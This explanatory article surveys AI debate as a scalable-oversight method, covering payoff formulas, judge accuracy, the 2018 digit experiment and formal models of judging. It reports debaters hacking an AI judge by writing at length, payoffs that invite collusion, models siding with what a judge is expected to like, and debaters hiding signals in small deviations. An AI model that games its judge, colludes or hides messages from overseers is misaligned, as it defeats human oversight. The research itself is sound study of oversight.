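# How AI debates are scored, and whether human judges learn which side is right

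## Two debaters, one judge, and what can be scored

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than the people training them. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for forms of supervision that keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

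### Answers that the supervisor cannot check

Much of current training relies on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by what they require of people. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can judge but not demonstrate others, such as steering a robot's joints through a backflip. On still harder tasks, people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after reading it, because the flaw is too subtle or the subject too difficult.

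Ratings become unreliable on those hardest tasks. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful. A model may also learn its judge's particular biases and exploit them to win reward, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

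Debate adds a second AI system with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. The criticism may also be mistaken, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to decide. In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. The game is zero-sum because whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

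Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium of this game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own. Their hope depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they were clear that only experiment can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly. But they saw that because nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

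"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches, summer temperatures or Hawaii. A full case for either destination would branch into a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. That path is informative only if both debaters are strong. If Bob had a good answer to the passport objection but failed to find it, the debate would reflect his skill more than the merits of Bali.

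The debate is mainly a training exercise. After training, a user can ask the system for its answer without running a debate. The debaters' payoff during training therefore matters because it shapes the answers people later receive with no opponent present.

### One debate from start to finish

Michael and colleagues published the full transcript of a debate about *The Cool War*, a science-fiction story of rival spies. The debaters were people, standing in for capable future AI systems. They debated why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The researchers randomly assigned one debater to defend A, the correct answer, and the other to defend B. Both debaters could read the story. The judge could see only what they wrote,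 which was limited to 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as verbatim.

The judge began with a credence, or probability, of 50% for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Debater A quoted a passage in which the police have arrested two Cuban agents with a cache of arms, and the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge lowered A's credence to 30%, thinking that A's evidence had not mentioned arms, and asked A whether the fat little Russian was really Pashkov.

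In the next round, Debater A pointed out the judge's oversight and quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. Debater B argued from the alliance between the Soviet Union and Cuba. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60% for A, and asked how the framing had worked. Debater A then quoted the decisive passage, in which Pashkov drops an invoice stolen from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car. The judge had also asked for a longer extract of the arms sale, and when Debater B supplied it as a last quotation, it happened to include the moment when Pashkov pockets that invoice. The judge noted that B had not contested any of A's evidence and ended the debate at 99% for A. The verdict, meaning the judge's final choice between the two answers, was A.

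Michael and colleagues picked this transcript because debate succeeded in it, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence of how often the procedure works. It does show why the opponent and the extra rounds are useful. The judge misread the opening statements and leaned toward the wrong answer, and a debater with a stake in the outcome was there to point out the mistake.

### Scoring the debater, the judge and the protocol

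Suppose the judge had stopped after the opening statements, at 30% for A and 70% for B. Debater B would have scored higher than Debater A, because a debater's score depends on how far the judge favours that debater's side. The judge would have scored badly, because A is true and the judge's score depends on the probability given to the true answer. At 99% for A, Debater A and the judge both score well, but the judge does so only because A is true.

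Win-based scoring rewards a debater for winning the verdict, or for the judge's credence in its side, whether or not that side is right. Knowledge-based scoring depends on how close the judge's belief comes to the true answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks its answer, which anyone can compute without knowing which answers are true. Computing judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the true answer, requires an answer key.

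A debater's win rate and the judge's accuracy are easy to confuse, and confusing them can hide a judge who is always wrong. When two copies of the same model debate, every verdict gives one copy a win and the other a loss, so the model's overall win rate is 50% whether the judge is always right or always wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) separates the two measures in a formal model, which treats the judge as a parameter of the game, like the rules, rather than as a player. It defines "debate error" as the distance between the outcome and the true answer, and neither debater's payoff includes that distance. Winning therefore tracks the truth only if the judge decides in a way that rewards true answers.

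The protocol, meaning the whole arrangement of roles, turns and rewards, can also be scored by whether an AI system does better under it when arguing for the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use an invented protocol, OpenTrust, to show why an accurate judge does not settle this. Under OpenTrust, the AI picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. If the AI is already mostly truthful, the judge will be mostly right, but the protocol provides no supervision because the AI would get the same reward for a lie. Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better an AI scores under a protocol when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. They call this the agent score difference, and it is zero under OpenTrust.

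A debate protocol may help a supervisor reach more accurate verdicts in a given session without making any model more truthful, so an experiment that shows the first may not establish the second. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes training models to be robustly truthful as the real goal.

### Choices in the design

Researchers run debate in several forms, and a result from one form need not carry over to another.

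Debate designs differ in who picks the sides. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one, so the rules never force anyone to lie. Most experiments instead assign the sides so that exactly one debater defends the true answer, which researchers need in order to test whether judges can tell which side is right. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their own first experiment, reasoning that if an honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also studies a compromise called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly and the other argues for the remaining answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines another variant, in which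 one system proposes an answer and the other criticises it.

Turns can be simultaneous or sequential. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write each round having seen only the earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's newest point, and in the last round the first speaker has no chance to reply. Simultaneous turns remove the second speaker's advantage, though Irving and colleagues thought the resulting game might be noisier or harder for AI systems to learn. Protocols also differ in whether the judge may ask questions between rounds, as the judge of the *Cool War* debate did. Khan and colleagues call the version with judge questions interactive debate.

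The most consequential choice is probably what advantage the debaters have over the judge. Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than people, but no such systems were available for testing in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead. With this information gap, as in the *Cool War* debate, the debaters can see evidence, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. With a capability gap, debaters and judge see the same material, but the debaters reason better. For example, Carro and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts and weaker models, with no hidden text.

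An information gap is easy to create and control, and verified quotations give the judge some evidence to rely on. But it captures only a narrow part of the real problem. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI to include mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and a quotation can't settle whether a step in a proof is valid. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked along which dimension the debaters know more. A debate about how to wire a house may behave quite differently from one about a short story. Another way to create a gap, from Sudhir and colleagues, is to give the debaters a tool, such as a calculator, and withhold it from the judge.

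Finally, the judge may be a person or a model. The method was designed around human judgment, which is slow and expensive. Irving and colleagues expected that models trained to predict human verdicts would have to decide most debates. Kenton and colleagues use weaker language models in place of people, which lets them run thousands of debates. A person brings prior beliefs to the question, while a model may have been trained on the story or the answer and could then reach the correct verdict without relying on the debate.

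### What debate has to beat

A judge who gets most questions right after a debate might have got them right anyway, so the simplest comparison is with a judge who sees only the question and the two answers. When the debate is about a text hidden from the judge, researchers can also test a judge who reads all of it, to estimate the best result any debate could achieve. Carro and colleagues make the comparison within each session by having the judge pick an answer and state their confidence before and after the debate.

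When there is an information gap, a judge working alone is a poor baseline for debate, because any debate, good or bad, provides evidence that the lone judge never sees. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to deal with this. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge asks questions. The consultant's answer is assigned at random and has an even chance of being correct. Their consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge received the same amount of text per round in both conditions and the main difference was the missing opponent.

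They also ran a consultancy on the *Cool War* question, with the consultant assigned the false answer, B. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant conceded that the Cubans get arrested with arms but never mentioned the invoice planted in the stolen car, and there was no opponent to bring it up. The judge ended at 60% for B but said that evidence might be hidden. This transcript is also hand-picked, but it shows the weakness that an opponent is supposed to fix.

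As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the judge of a consultancy is also in much the same position as an ordinary AI user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Unlike a consultant, however, a deployed model is not designed to be wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues describe their version of consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, and other researchers have criticised it as too easy to beat.

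In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its side. Training rewards the consultant according to the probability the judge assigns to its chosen answer. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, a consultant trained to maximize this reward will choose the true answer, even if honesty itself isn't rewarded. One of the experimenters who had assigned sides at random defended the method in a reply to the post. If a model is right 90% of the time when it chooses its side, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, and the experiment shows very little about supervision. Random assignment starts both conditions at even odds, which makes it easier to see any information the judge gains.

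Another commenter doubted the premise that truth is easier to defend when there is no opponent. A capable model can write equally plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is irrational and that it is rational, and a non-expert who reads only one may accept it. Placing the two arguments side by side already helps. In double consultancy, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists among the existing baselines, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither consultant replies to the other. This tests how much of debate's value comes just from seeing both arguments.

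## Paying debaters for the verdict

Let p be the judge's final credence in Debater A's answer, and 1 − p the judge's credence in Debater B's. A payoff is win-based if it depends only on the verdict or on p, and if moving the judge toward a debater's own side never lowers that debater's payoff. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so researchers need a separate argument that the winners will tend to be right.

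### Payoff formulas

The simplest scheme gives one point to the debater whose answer the judge chooses and nothing to the other. A more graded scheme rewards each debater with the probability the judge assigns to its answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, took eight votes from an AI judge on each debate and gave each side its share, so a six-to-two split gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a judge who is 75% confident that A is correct, which earns Debater A a small positive reward and Debater B a small negative one. Bowman gave no formula, but subtracting one half from each probability would give rewards of +0.25 and −0.25.

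Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of p, the judge's credence in that debater's side. This score is zero when p is 1 and falls ever more steeply as p approaches zero. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also tried the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The table gives each payoff for Bowman's judge, assuming the verdict goes to A.

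| Payoff to each debater | Debater A | Debater B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for the verdict | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Credence in own side | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Credence minus one half | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Log of credence | −0.42 | −2.00 | −2.42 |
| Log-odds | +1.58 | −1.58 | 0 |

Under both points for the verdict and plain credence, the two debaters' payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum rather than zero-sum. Subtracting one half from every payoff makes it zero-sum without changing which strategies are best.

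Under the log score, the two debaters' scores don't add up to a constant. Their sum is −2 when the judge is undecided, −2.42 when the judge is 75% confident in one side, and −6.66 at 99%. Suppose two evenly matched debaters expect the judge to end at either 99% or 1% for A, with equal chances. Each expects a log score of about −3.33. If they could agree to keep the judge at 50%, each would get −1, so both would gain from leaving the judge uninformed. Under plain credence, each expects 0.5 either way, so the deal gains them nothing. Kovařík and Carey warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that payoffs that are not zero-sum can encourage deals of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

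The payoff also affects how a losing debater behaves. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight because only winning counts, not the margin. A losing debater might similarly search for a subtle but important argument, or make a misleading claim. For example, a debater at 30% might be able to make a risky claim that is equally likely to move the judge to 55% or 5%. If only the verdict counts, the gamble raises the debater's chance of winning from zero to one half. Under plain credence it gains nothing on average, and under the log score it lowers the expected payoff from −1.74 to −2.59. Irving and colleagues suggested a graded score between −1 and 1 for this reason, though it would require more of the judge.

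The log score therefore discourages gambling but makes collusion possible, while plain credence makes debaters neutral about risk and gives them nothing to gain by colluding. Arnesen and colleagues also found plain credence slightly better as a training reward. Models trained on the log and the log-odds won 41% and 42% of their debates, respectively, against a model trained on plain credence. But these win rates measure skill at winning, and a model that is better at winning isn't necessarily more truthful.

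Some experiments use instructions instead of a numerical reward for winning. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues told debaters to use both logic and persuasive rhetoric, reminded them that winning was the primary objective, and forbade them to concede.

### Why winning might favour the truth

The case for rewarding debaters for winning rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, Michael and colleagues reason, training debaters to win should teach them to avoid claims that an opponent can refute to the judge's satisfaction. For this to work, a lie must have a flaw that the opponent can find and expose within the debate, the opponent must gain by exposing it, and the judge must recognise the flaw and rule accordingly.

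A debate can expose a lie even when the judge cannot check the whole claim. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge cannot count them all. Alice must state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice must split that half again. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes counting tasks like this one and perfect play in many board games.

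Bob can't always trace a lie to a false step. If Alice reports how a random process turned out, she can choose the chance events so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob no false step to point to. Two debaters also can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if neither can show the coin. And an argument may be so large that neither debater can locate its flaw.

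The zero-sum payoff rewards a debater for exposing its opponent's lies, but doesn't guarantee that it can. Irving and colleagues suggested having one model play both sides, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that a weaker one can't refute. They also worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters are honest, they may lose the ability to point out lies, and then one of them can go back to lying and win for a while.

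Two equally strong debaters can also share a mistake. After Bowman's talk, an audience member asked what happens if both AI systems lack the right theory, so that a wrong argument looks sound and the opponent finds no reply. Bowman answered that the judge has to check the evidence and the logic directly, and that a successful case will often be close to a proof. This makes debate slow and expensive, and it shifts much of the work of finding errors from the opponent to the judge.

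*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested when an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and tasks, and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's position instead of just summarising it, so rewarding a critic for objecting is not enough.

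Irving and colleagues want judges to rule against a debater for a single exposed flaw, even if the debater's other arguments hold up, because this lets a short debate replace a long one. People may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. People's prior beliefs can also outweigh a sound refutation.

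In early runs of their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the critic's length. The critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the AI judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining some points fully. The researchers think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless designers restrict them. The early runs are the clearest counterexample to the idea that competition alone favours truth, because the critic was rewarded for winning and had every chance to speak, yet it learned to be long-winded.

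Bowman's safeguard is to make winning harder. Even if one side argued much better, the judge should stay at 50% unless that side has given fully satisfactory evidence. Many debates will then end undecided, which Bowman accepts as long as the decided ones are right. Another questioner asked whether the best strategy might still be to hide mistakes in the judge's blind spots. Bowman expected careful judges to learn to avoid a fallacy after enough corrections, but conceded that if human reasoning has flaws that training cannot remove, "then none of this works".

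In most debate studies, "lying" means defending the answer that the researchers have marked as wrong, whatever the debater believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about lying more directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 questions on which every model held a steady view. The models then debated these questions with a less capable model as judge, and they were more persuasive when defending what they believed.

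Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying is harder. The support is limited because the questions had no known true answers. The result links persuasiveness to belief, so a sincerely mistaken debater would have the same advantage as one who is right. Two other findings count against the claim. When another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better. And when a debater could choose its side after reading that the judge leaned against its own view, it tended to choose the judge's side, though the actual judge had instructions to be neutral. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters who are free to choose their answers would choose true ones, but these models tended to choose what they expected the judge to like.

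Theorists have tried to prove that rewarding debaters for winning leads to honest answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives one debater a payoff V and the other −V, and counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to the correct answer on almost all questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. Training debaters to maximise their win rate under this protocol would then make them honest on all but a small fraction of questions. These theorems take the judge's answers to small questions as given, so they do not show how well real people answer them.

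### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a sustained argument, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment without language. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest debater named the true digit and the liar named a false one. They then took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, four or six in total. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones.

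The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It ruled for whichever of the two named digits better fitted the pixels it was given. A search program played both debaters. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so it played almost optimally.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar not committed | Honest debater's win rate, liar committed |
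|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the game as described, in which the liar has to name a digit at the start and stick to it. For each image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, so its win rate can fairly be compared with the judge's accuracy at picking one digit out of ten. In the version without commitment, the liar won if the judge believed any wrong digit, so it could change its lie as the pixels were revealed. With four pixels, forcing the liar to commit raised the honest debater's win rate by more than 25 percentage points.

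Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has ink. The judge and the opponent were both capable enough, but the lies won because the rules excluded this evidence.

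The honest debater also did better when the liar moved first. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. With commitment, the gap was smaller (90.4% and 87.4%).

This early experiment showed that honesty can have an advantage when nobody can fake the evidence and both sides play almost perfectly, but it could not show how people respond to arguments. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, because each lie needed another to support it. A debater who said that a cat's green eye was a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. These games were informal, and Irving and colleagues left the formal experiment to others.

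### When the truth loses with honest evidence

The image game inspired the mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Kovařík and Carey describe the world as a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on these features. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N rounds. The judge updates a belief by the rules of probability, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

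A debater's payoff is the distance from the judge's final belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance to its own. Suppose the judge's final belief is 0.7 after one debater answered 0.8 and the other answered 0.4. The first debater gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the other gets −0.2. The winning answer, 0.8, may still be far from the truth, which would make the debate error large.

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never state a false feature, because the opponent would point it out and the judge would check and punish it. But debaters still choose which true features to reveal, and that choice alone can lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

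If the answer depends on at most N features, each debater has enough turns to reveal all of them, and the best strategy is to give the true answer. But with N + 1 relevant features, the debate error can be as large as 1, and for some questions it averages one half.

Kovařík and Carey describe several ways for this to happen. One is that some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a plan works only if ten separate conditions hold, each of which looks like a coin flip to the judge. All ten do hold, but the debate has only five rounds, so the honest debater can establish only five of them while its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge still sees the other five as coin flips and gives the plan a 1 in 32 chance of working, or about 3%. A debater who answers 3% will therefore beat one who gives the true answer, 100%.

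Other debates never settle. If the answer depends on whether an even or an odd number of conditions hold, the judge learns nothing until the last condition is known. If the judge starts out expecting each condition to fail, though, each one that holds flips the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, which forces the honest debater to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that removes it. Some of these distractions take several turns to answer, and the debate may end before the honest debater has made its own case.

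The results are better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. The strengths of the evidence add up on the log-odds scale, and each debater does best by presenting its strongest points. On that scale, the judge's error is the difference between the total strengths of the evidence each side has left over. Suppose one side has points of strength 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 3 and 2. After two rounds both have presented 3 and 2, and a judge who began at 50% is back at 50%. The full evidence favours the first side by 3, which in base-2 log-odds means odds of 8 to 1.

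Debates can also come close to the truth early if each feature matters much less than the one before. Kovařík and Carey prove that when each feature has half the influence of the one before and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error is at most L / 2^k, where L measures how much the answer can vary and k is the square root of the number of rounds, rounded down. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most L / 16.

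The model also implies that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the payoffs a great deal, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This can be checked without an answer key. In 2025, Carro and colleagues found such an effect in debates with alternating turns, which clearly favoured the second speaker. But a debate can be unaffected by speaking order and still not track the truth. In the example of the ten conditions, the judge ends at 3% whoever speaks first, and is almost entirely wrong.

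### Announcing the rule in advance

Kovařík and Carey's judge takes the evidence at face value, and so misses that one side has much more evidence it hasn't presented. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) let the judge plan for this. Before the debate, the judge publicly commits to a rule that sets each side's chance of winning for every pair of submissions the two sides could make. The debaters still care only about winning, and the judge tries to find a rule under which the right side wins.

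In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 relevant cases, 32 point one way and 8 the other, but the politician does not know which way the majority points and has no time to check them all. Two economists know every case and want opposite answers to win. Each submits four cases. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a case that does not support their side loses at once.

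Both economists can easily find four good cases, so the submissions alone look like a tie. But the economist with 32 cases can pick four in 35,960 ways, while the one with 8 can do so in only 70. The politician can exploit this difference by announcing an arbitrary preference, for example for countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have examples that fit.

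Heckett and Conitzer generalize this trick. For each side, the politician "highlights" each possible set of four cases with a probability of about 0.45%. If only one economist submits a highlighted set, that economist wins. If neither does, the politician tosses a coin. If both do, the winner is the one the politician randomly chose in advance for that pair of sets.

On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side about 0.3. Most of the time the weaker side has none and loses immediately. If it has one, each of the stronger side's sets has an even chance of beating it, so with about 162 sets the stronger side almost certainly has one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician can pick the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

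Under this method, the stronger economist must know the opponent's available sets in order to choose one that beats them. When the debaters do not know each other's evidence, Heckett and Conitzer use a simpler rule. The judge announces a random ranking of all possible submissions, and the higher-ranked submission wins. Each debater submits its highest-ranked option. If the right side has m options and the wrong side has n, the wrong side wins with probability n / (m + n). For the economists, this probability is 70 / 36,030, or about 0.2%.

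Much of the accuracy here comes from asking for four cases at once. If each economist submitted a single case, the same formula would give the wrong side 8 chances in 40, an error of 20%. The stronger side has four times as many cases as the weaker side, but over 500 times as many sets of four.

As the right side's advantage grows, the error shrinks faster when debaters know each other's options. In that case, the best achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in the ratio m / n. Otherwise, it falls roughly in proportion to n / m. Heckett and Conitzer prove that no rule can do fundamentally better in general when debaters don't know each other's options, because in some of these games every rule has an error of at least n / (2m).

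Finding the best rule for a particular debate is much harder than using one. A computer can calculate the error of a given rule in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. But deciding whether any rule exists under which the right side always wins is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The random rules avoid this difficulty by accepting a small error. Size is also an obstacle, since the full rule in the politician's example is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

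The method also makes a large assumption, that the right side has more verifiable arguments available. This replaces the claim that lies are hard to defend, and nobody in the model refutes anything. The assumption fits the economists' model, where the right answer is by definition the one with more cases behind it. On other questions, a false answer may have many accurate anecdotes in its favour while the true answer has a single decisive proof. A rule that rewards having more arguments to choose from would then favour the false answer.

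### Winning with a correct verdict

Even if the right side always won, a reward based on the verdict would do little to determine how it won. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements can lead to the same correct verdict. A debater can choose among them to serve some other purpose, such as shaping what the judge believes about an unrelated matter, and still receive the full reward.

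They work this out for a debate in which one side reports a series of probabilities and the other may challenge any report it considers inaccurate. The judge's check allows a small margin of error, so a debater can make each report slightly too high or too low depending on some hidden fact unrelated to the question. These deviations do not affect who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for consistent deviations across several rounds. This reduces the room for such signals but does not remove them entirely, and it gives the judge more to check.

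## What the judge should decide when not every claim can be checked

Even a short debate contains more claims than most judges can check. Because the debaters' payoffs depend on the verdict, training will push them toward whatever unchecked claims the judge tends to accept. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the research discussion site AI Alignment Forum, Abram Demski (2020) asked which rule the judge should follow. The judge could rule for the side that seems more likely to be right, or could reward claims that stand up to attack and penalise those that do not, whatever the judge privately thinks of the answer.

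### Ruling for the likelier answer

In reply to Demski, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy recommended that judges state their honest opinion. A bare win or loss gives debaters little to learn from early in training, when both argue badly, so Kosoy suggested starting with models trained on human debates, or letting the system observe people until it can predict how they judge.

Demski was more concerned about what the judge knows before the debate begins. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, and Demski imagined the second debater choosing after seeing the first one's answer. A competent first debater takes the best answer, so the second has to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will favour the first debater before reading any arguments. Suppose the first debater is right 95% of the time. The odds in its favour start at 19 to 1, so an honest judge will rule against it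 only if the objections are more than 19 times as likely to come up when its answer is wrong as when it is right. The first debater could argue carelessly and still win most of the time, so training would do little to teach it to support its answers.

Letting both debaters answer at once removes this bias, but both are usually copies of one network and may keep giving the same answer. Kosoy suggested rewarding each debater with the judge's probability for its own answer minus the probability for the other's. Two identical answers would then score zero each, and Demski objected that the debaters would learn nothing from such rounds. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, proposed discarding those rounds and having the debaters generate new answers, or rewarding debaters early in training for giving different answers. Demski came to think that some fix of this sort would work, and agreed that assigning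 the sides in advance greatly reduces the difficulty.

None of these fixes helps with arguments too large for any judge to read in full. Demski understood debate to cover such arguments, as long as each step makes sense to a person. But a judge who has seen one branch of a huge argument has no informed opinion on the whole. Kosoy doubted that large arguments break down so neatly, and noted that debate would be useful even without them, since an AI system might quickly find answers that a person can follow from beginning to end. The judge can reasonably give an honest opinion on those answers, but needs a policy for the parts of larger arguments that nobody has examined.

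In school debating contests, a statement stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes that in turn. Demski considered this rule and rejected it. It lets a debater win by making more claims than the opponent has time to answer, and it gives a claim made in the last minute the same standing as one that survived an hour of attack.

### Crediting claims that a debater could have defended

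Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, answered Demski with a rule that depends on how many rounds are left. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have written. If N + 1 rounds remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended all their statements in a debate of N rounds. If they disagree about a claim, they spend the remaining rounds on that claim alone, and whoever wins that dispute wins the whole debate.

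Take a debate about whether an old bridge can carry a 30-tonne truck. Debater A says it can, because engineers designed it for 40 tonnes and last year's inspection found no damage. Debater B says it can't. The judge cannot check either of A's reasons, and two rounds remain.

If B challenges nothing, the judge assumes A could have backed up both reasons, and rules for A. Suppose instead B objects that the inspectors looked only at the north half of the bridge, and A insists they looked at all of it. The design limit and the truck no longer matter. In the last round, each debater quotes the inspection report, and the judge reads two short passages. If they show that the inspectors never visited the south half, B wins.

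Now suppose A uses the final turn to add that another firm inspected the south half. B has no turn left to object, so B's silence is not evidence for the claim, and the judge should believe it only as far as it is plausible on its own. Christiano made this point about any argument of the form "X because Y and Z". At the end of a debate, the judge should accept such an argument only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise, "I don't know, but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X".

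B's victory shows only that A made a claim it couldn't defend, and A loses under this rule even if its answer about the bridge was right. Christiano expected this pressure to make debaters honest over time. A false justification may win early in training, but once opponents learn to challenge it, only claims that a debater can defend will keep winning. Staying vague doesn't help either, because a debater who gives reasons beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the other side's. Christiano said that under a later version of the rules, the debate would return to the original question after the dispute over one claim, with a penalty for the debater who had overreached.

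Christiano acknowledged that the assumption about unchallenged claims is false at the start of training, because weak debaters miss obvious objections. Even after training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much by objecting. Christiano said the open research question was how much a judge can conclude when two rival answers would both survive N rounds of attack. The hope was that the judge could draw stronger conclusions as N increases.

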